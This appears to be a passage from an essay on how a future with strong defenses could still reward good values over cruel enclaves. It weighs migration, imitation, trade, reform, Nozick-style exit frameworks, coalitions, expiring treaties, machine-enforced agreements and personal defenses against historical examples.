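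A cruel enclave is no better for the people inside it because it is a small share of the world. North Korea has only about 0.3 percent of humanity, but that is 26 million people. In a settled galaxy, an enclave with a thousandth of the stars would still have at least 100 million stars, enough room for more victims than the number of people who have ever lived on Earth.

Outsiders may not be able to tell which kind of enclave they are looking at. Estimates of deaths in North Korea's 1990s famine range from a few hundred thousand to more than 3 million, because hardly anyone from outside could go in and count.

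## What else a defensive world needs to reward good values

If a cruel enclave had near-perfect defenses, outsiders could do little to free its people. The people would have to leave, or their rulers would have to copy a better neighbor, accept a bargain or give way to reformers. Free societies could gain on unfree ones in the same peaceful ways. But migration, imitation, trade and reform each need conditions that strong borders don't provide, and strong borders make some of them harder to meet.

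### Moving somewhere better

In 2009, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how cultures evolve, published a model of migration toward better-off groups. In the model, two societies follow different customs, one of which makes everyone who shares it better off. People move to the better-off society more often than they leave it. Within each society, people do best by following the custom most of their neighbors follow, so newcomers have a reason to adopt it.

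The result depends on whether newcomers adapt faster than they arrive. If they do, most people end up with the better custom, but never everyone, because some always move the other way. If newcomers arrive faster than they adapt, one custom can take over everywhere, and it may be the worse one if its society started out much larger.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, two societies start with equal populations. Each year 1.2 percent of the people in the worse society move to the better one, and 0.8 percent of those in the better one move the other way. The better society's share of the total population rises toward 60 percent, reaching 55 percent in about 34 years.

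At the same rates, a republic with only 10 percent of the population would take in newcomers equal to almost 11 percent of its residents in the first year. If they kept their old customs, the republic could soon resemble the place they had left. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* argues more generally that migration without acculturation (newcomers taking on local ways) wears away the differences between groups, so selection can no longer favor one group over another. A small, good society may therefore have to turn people away to preserve the qualities that attract them.

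Selection is usually slower when it works by destroying groups. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated its speed from anthropologists' records of warfare in New Guinea, where between about 2 and 31 percent of the groups in a region disappeared each generation. They concluded that a custom which helped groups survive would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups.

Some rough arithmetic gives a similar answer. Suppose that each generation, 20 percent of the groups without a custom disappear, all the groups with it survive, and the survivors fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. The custom then takes about 41 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to spread from 1 percent of groups to 99 percent. If only 2 percent disappeared each generation, it would take more than 11,000 years.

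When a New Guinea clan disappeared after a defeat, most of its members usually survived by fleeing to other groups, which absorbed them (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich 2003). Even this violent kind of selection therefore worked partly through migration. Strong defenses would prevent such defeats, but people could still join more successful neighbors if the neighbors let them in.

Neighboring countries often don't admit people who want to leave, and border defenses that can stop an army can also keep out refugees. In July 1938, delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss Jewish refugees. Germany was still letting Jews leave, after taking most of what they owned, but hardly any of the countries agreed to admit more of them.

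The United Nations estimated that about 304 million people, less than 4 percent of humanity, lived outside their country of birth in 2024. If migration ran at a tenth of the rates in the example, the better society would take about 350 years to get halfway to its final share, which is not much faster than warfare in New Guinea. Far more people would like to move than do. About 16 percent of adults tell Gallup they would like to settle permanently in another country.

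Migration also rewards things besides good government. The law professor Somin (2018) argues that people who can "vote with their feet" go where they have more opportunity and can produce more, and that development follows. But a rich autocracy can offer opportunity too. Nearly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners. Most earn more than they could at home, but they have no vote and the government can deport them. If those workers count toward the country's share of the world's population, migration has rewarded a wealthy monarchy.

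### Copying what works

A society can adopt a neighbor's better institutions without anyone migrating. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and within about sixty years most independent countries had done the same, few of them because an occupying army forced them to. Women's suffrage spread far faster than the rates estimated for New Guinea, and a perfect border would not have prevented it.

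In a review of the evidence, *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, Smith (2020) notes that copying successful groups can spread cooperation, while copying successful individuals often spreads selfishness. If one village requires everyone to help repair its dam, a second village that copies the rule gets a better dam. But a villager who copies the richest man in his own village may be copying someone who got rich by skipping the repairs. In experiments Smith describes, people playing games for money tended to copy the highest earners, who were often the most selfish, and cooperation fell.

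Rulers can make the same choice as the villager. A president who wants to stay in office will study other presidents who have held on to power, rather than studying Denmark to learn how to make his country prosper. Russia passed a law in 2012 that made some groups with foreign funding register as "foreign agents". Georgia's government pushed through a similar law in 2024, over the objections of huge crowds who called it "the Russian law".

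Even a ruler who wants better institutions may find them harder to copy than machines. Engineers can copy a bridge from its design, but a visitor to a courthouse can't easily see why the judges refuse bribes. A country also can't try out honest courts for a month, because they work only after most people expect them to last.

When imitation does work, the society that had the idea first doesn't gain a larger share of the world from it. If the tyranny copied the republic's constitution and kept it, the republic might still own 23 percent of the world, but people in the other 77 percent would be much freer. Anyone who cares about good values more than the republic should be happy with that, because the values would have spread.

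### Buying better treatment

People with different values can sometimes all get more of what they want by trading. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a hypothetical contest between deep ecologists, who want to leave nature alone, and people who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. If each side has an even chance of winning everything, and winning is worth 100, each can expect 50. They could instead agree to reduce animal suffering only in the ways that disturb nature least, which in the example gives each side 60 for certain.

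Such bargains could be very large in a settled universe, like the earlier example of trading distant galaxies for nearby stars. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add that even a small minority with little power could get nearly everything it wanted this way if the majority was content with the Milky Way.

The same reasoning applies to cruelty. If decent treatment of digital people would cost an owner 1 unit of resources and a kind society valued it at 10, any price between 1 and 10 would leave both better off. But the kind society has to pay, so a republic that spent a tenth of its 23 percent share on better treatment for other people's subjects would be left with about 21 percent. Trade can therefore improve outcomes without selecting for good values, because it reduces the share held by the people who cared.

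MacAskill and Moorhouse are cautious about how much of this trade would happen. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 percent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 percent return, so rich people don't reliably spend on others. Trade also does little when both sides want as many resources as possible for incompatible uses. Two religions that each want every star system devoted to worshipping their own god have little to offer each other, although either could make a good bargain with environmentalists. And if only a few people end up with power, perhaps nobody with the right values will be left to bargain.

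Threats are a more serious problem. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless a person who does care hands over resources. People with good values may be less willing to make such threats, so they could lose much of what they own even if nobody carried one out.

Cheap defense stops a ruler from robbing his neighbors, but it makes extortion a worse problem, because he can threaten to torture his own subjects and nobody can get in to stop him. If a unit of resources used for torture did 20 times as much harm as a unit used well did good, using just under 5 percent of all resources for torture would cancel out all the good done with the rest. Decent societies could refuse ever to give in, which would remove most of the reason to make threats, but a ruler who didn't believe them might carry out a few threats to test them. MacAskill and Moorhouse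 suggest that preventing threats may be worth large sacrifices, but they doubt that everyone would accept and keep to a legal system that reliably prevented them.

### Reform from within

Reform can end an abuse even when it is profitable. In 1833 Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire, after more than a million people had signed petitions and about two years after a huge revolt by enslaved people in Jamaica. The government paid the owners £20 million, around 40 percent of its annual spending, and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Britain made this change without a rival outcompeting it first. The petitions worked because Parliament had reason to fear public opinion, and the revolt worked because holding people in slavery by force was becoming dangerous.

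Reform can also make a country worse. Mississippi's leaders wrote a new constitution in 1890 with a poll tax and a literacy test, mainly to stop Black citizens from voting. By 1892, only about 6 percent of eligible Black men were registered to vote. Reform rewards whoever can persuade or outvote the people who control the rules, and the people it harms may have no say.

Free argument doesn't guarantee a good result either. MacAskill and Moorhouse think objective moral truths, if they exist, would strike most people as strange, and people who learned them might not want to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to end up agreeing. Some ideas might also spread because they are contagious, and might make people who adopt them less willing to reconsider, so even a society that had been open to correction for centuries could adopt a false one.

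Smith's review suggests that people shape their group's rules partly for their own benefit. This often helps the whole group, especially during conflict with outsiders, when members win or lose together. In a long peace, without an outside enemy, people may put more of that effort into gaining an advantage over fellow citizens.

Easy migration can also weaken pressure for reform, because the people most likely to demand change are often the first to leave, as the economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, probably including many of its critics. But when tens of thousands escaped through Hungary in 1989, their departure helped set off protests by those who remained, and some of the crowds in Leipzig chanted "We're staying here". Hirschman later wrote that exit and protest had strengthened each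 other that year.

Being able to vote matters even when people are free to leave. Robbett (2014), in *Voting with hands and feet*, ran an experiment in which people with different preferences moved freely between groups. Larger groups paid better, but people also wanted a group policy close to their own ideal. When each group's policy was fixed, people separated by preference even where mixed groups would have earned them more. When members could also vote on the policy, they usually formed groups of the best size.

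AIP (the American Institute of Physics) describes a mathematical model by Lee and colleagues in which migration often benefits both the people who move and society as a whole, even though moving and searching for a better place take resources. The model also covers what happens to those left behind. In a real tyranny, they might include anyone too old, poor or closely watched to travel, and they would need reform even more after the bolder critics had gone.

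### Utopias with a way out

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the freedom to leave the basis of a whole political order in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He began with a thought experiment:

1. You may imagine any world you like, along with the people in it, and it comes into existence.
2. Everyone in your world can do the same, and can leave for the world they have imagined.
3. A world lasts only if nobody in it would rather live in some other world that would also last.

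In a lasting world, nobody can take advantage of you for long, because if you contributed more than you got back, the people of some other world would gain by offering you a better deal. Nozick concluded that no single community could be best for everyone, and that utopia would be a framework in which people could found, join and leave many kinds of community. Some communities could be very strict, as long as their members had chosen to be there.

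The right to leave rewards communities for giving people reasons to stay, but communities give the strongest reasons to people whom other communities want. A surgeon would be welcome almost anywhere, while someone who needs constant care and can't work may have the same right to leave but nowhere to go.

Nozick recognized that real communities, unlike those in his thought experiment, can attack one another or keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. He therefore thought some central authority would have to protect the framework, and he admitted that children raised difficult problems.

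Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described a similar arrangement in his 2014 essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*. In a world with plenty of empty islands, anybody who disliked their society could found another. One government over all the islands would leave most matters to the communities, but it would stop them from making war on or otherwise harming one another. It would also stop them from trapping their members or indoctrinating their children so thoroughly that the right to leave meant nothing.

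The last task is hard even in a mild case like *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the Court should have asked what the children wanted. Most Amish children later choose to join the church, but it's hard to tell how much this is because they are content and how much because they are unprepared for life elsewhere. An authority would risk leaving some children trapped if it intervened too little, and ending a way of life that many of its members love if it intervened too much.

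Hanke and Heine point out that theories of beneficial competition between governments assume that citizens can move, and that an overarching framework for migration is itself difficult to design. Cheap defense would prevent wars between islands, which is one of the central authority's jobs. But it would also make it much harder for the authority to do another of its jobs, opening an island that won't let people leave.

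### Whoever can open the gates

The main difficulty is that anyone who can force a well-defended tyranny to let its people leave can also breach the defenses of a good society of the same size. If nobody has that power, good societies are safe but the tyrant's subjects are trapped. An enforcer with that power could free them, but everyone's safety and freedom would then depend on the enforcer's values.

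The United States in the 1850s had such an enforcer. Anthony Burns escaped from slavery in Virginia and reached Boston, where most people opposed slavery. In 1854 the federal government used soldiers and marines to return him to his owner. A decade later the federal army was freeing millions of enslaved people in the South. Boston could not have resisted Burns's return without weakening the federal power that later made their emancipation possible.

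A coalition could be safer than a single enforcer. Suppose one unit of defense stops r units of attack and every society spends the same fraction of its resources on arms. All the others together can then breach a society only if its share of the world's resources is below

1 / (1 + r)

When r is 10, the limit is about 9 percent. A tyranny below that limit has to worry about uniting the world against it, while a good society with a few large allies is fairly safe. When r is 100, the limit falls to about 1 percent, and even a united world could do nothing about anyone above it. People who hope to leave may therefore be better off with moderately strong defenses than with nearly perfect ones.

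The objection is that a coalition enforces what its members agree on, which may be wrong. In 1750, governments that permitted slavery controlled most of the world's resources. They would have been more likely to unite against a society that sheltered runaways than against one that kept slaves.

### Terms agreed before anyone settles

Governments could instead agree on a right to leave before anyone has territory to defend. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests delaying large claims on space resources and making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Such a rule could take effect only once the space economy reached, for example, 1 percent of the size of Earth's. MacAskill thinks an advocate might add a clause like this to a new law without much opposition. The same clause could require every new settlement to let its people leave.

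Agreement should be easier at that stage because few people know yet whether they will be rulers or subjects. But MacAskill warns that the governments concerned don't take rapid expansion seriously, and that US policy is very permissive toward private companies that extract space resources.

The strongest objection is that founders may stop obeying once they are far away and well defended. The Massachusetts Bay Company received a royal charter in 1629, and its leaders took the document with them across the Atlantic. Between 1659 and 1661 the colony hanged four Quakers who had returned after it banished them. Charles II ordered the executions to stop, but his courts did not annul the charter until 1684. His successor then put New England under a governor with no elected assembly. The crown used the same power to protect Quakers and to end the colonists' self-government, and with better defenses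 the colonists could have ignored it in both cases.

### Treaties that machines enforce

Machines inside each country could enforce a treaty without an outside army. Forethought extends the idea of a self-enforcing constitution to pairs of countries, each of which would verify that the other's machines obey the treaty. This would require a way to read an AI's goals from its inner workings, which MacAskill expects future research to make possible. The treaty could require every border machine to let through anyone who asked to leave, so nobody would need the ability to breach a border.

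This is probably the neatest answer to the central difficulty, but a tyrant who relies on keeping people in has good reason not to sign. Before his border was secure, other countries could have offered him security in return. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet government got Western countries to accept Europe's postwar borders, and in exchange it made promises on human rights and the reunion of divided families. It broke many of them and imprisoned people who tried to monitor them. A ruler whose border was already impregnable would have much less reason to make even an empty promise, so the best time to bargain with him is while he still fears invasion.

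A treaty that nobody can break would also preserve any mistake in it. For example, it might guarantee "citizens" the right to leave but not mention digital people, who would then be unable to leave for as long as the machines kept working.

MacAskill's remedy is to make new laws and institutions explicitly temporary, so that people have to approve them again after, say, 20 years. His model is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began under interim agreements in 1964 and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. Because the first terms were temporary, countries that disliked them were more willing to join.

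He also cites Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults who had made a law would be dead by then. If people stopped aging, his method would no longer give an expiry date.

Madison replied that regular expiry would weaken respect for government and leave property rights uncertain as each deadline approached. Failure to renew is a bigger problem here. If a pause on claiming stars expires, whoever has the fastest ships benefits, and subjects whose guarantee of exit expires lose it when their ruler is strongest. So a temporary treaty needs a fair default, such as keeping the stars unclaimed or letting subjects leave until everyone agrees on something else.

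### Trade in return for exit

Open societies could refuse to trade with anyone who stops people from leaving. The United States tried this with the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which became law in January 1975 and denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet Union rejected a trade agreement over it within days. About 35,000 Soviet Jews had left in 1973, but only about 13,000 left in 1975. The number then rose to 51,000 in 1979 and fell to fewer than 1,000 in 1984. The law stayed the same throughout, so these changes seem to have had more to do with general relations with Washington.

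Romania's response shows how paying a government to let people leave can reward it for holding them back. Romania received normal American trade terms in 1975 and let some people go, but it also charged West Germany a fee for each ethnic German who left. Once the government learned that it could sell permission to leave, it had a reason to refuse anyone nobody had paid for.

The strongest objection is that withholding trade would put little pressure on the worst regimes. A large empire that makes nearly everything itself would lose little, and at technological maturity almost any society could do without trade. A regime that most of its people would leave if they could has far more to lose from letting them go than from giving up foreign goods. Conditions on trade are more likely to work on small countries with moderately bad governments, though that could still help a lot of people.

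### Defending people as well as borders

The last way around the difficulty is to give individuals defenses of their own. MacAskill suggests developing communication tools that even governments with advanced AI would find hard to censor. Iranians have already smuggled in satellite terminals to get around government internet shutdowns. More ambitious defenses could include armor, small drones that guard one person, or medical implants that nobody else can control. If a ruler couldn't easily arrest or starve his subjects, he would have to persuade them to stay.

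Personal defense fits Buterin's hope for defenses that the people they protect can own and run. But the people who would need such tools most live under closed regimes, which would try hardest to keep the tools out. Even someone safe from the police may still depend on the state for food or air.

The central difficulty also arises with individuals. No one could stop a murderer who had perfect personal defenses, and a parent who had them could hold a child captive for life. But anyone able to override that parent's defenses could override everyone else's too. Most people would probably want a court with a warrant to have that power, but then each person's safety would depend on who controls the court.

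### Who could supply the conditions

Few of these conditions are useful alone. The right to leave is of little use if nobody will admit the person leaving, and a treaty may be much less useful to people who have never heard of it. The table lists what each condition tends to reward, including some unwelcome results, and who could supply it.

| Condition | What it rewards | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
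| People can leave, and somewhere else will admit them | Places people want to live, including rich and unjust ones | The governments of destination countries; founders of new settlements |
| Newcomers adopt local customs as fast as they arrive | Customs that attract people, even in small societies | Schools, employers and neighbors in the receiving society |
| Outsiders can see how other societies work | Institutions with visible benefits; also methods that keep rulers in office | Journalists, travelers and makers of tools that resist censorship |
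| Contracts hold, and threats don't pay | Anyone with something that others value | Trading partners with courts or AI systems that both sides can inspect |
| Critics can speak, and ordinary people have some power over rulers | Persuasive ideas, whether or not they are true | Citizens, for as long as rulers need their votes, work or obedience |
| Only a broad coalition can breach a border | Societies with many friends, and whatever values most of the powerful share | Governments that agree to limit their defenses as well as their weapons |
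| A right to leave exists before settlement begins | Founders who can keep people without force | The governments and companies that launch the first ships |
| Machines in every country enforce the treaty | Whatever its authors wrote down, including their mistakes | Governments that still want something from one another |
| Major rules expire unless people renew them | Institutions that people would choose again; also whoever gains from the default | The authors of treaties and constitutions |
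| Trade depends on letting people leave | Governments that value foreign goods more than control; also those that sell exit | Large open economies acting together |
| Individuals have defenses of their own | Rulers who persuade; also criminals and abusive parents | Engineers, and anyone who can get the tools to closed societies |
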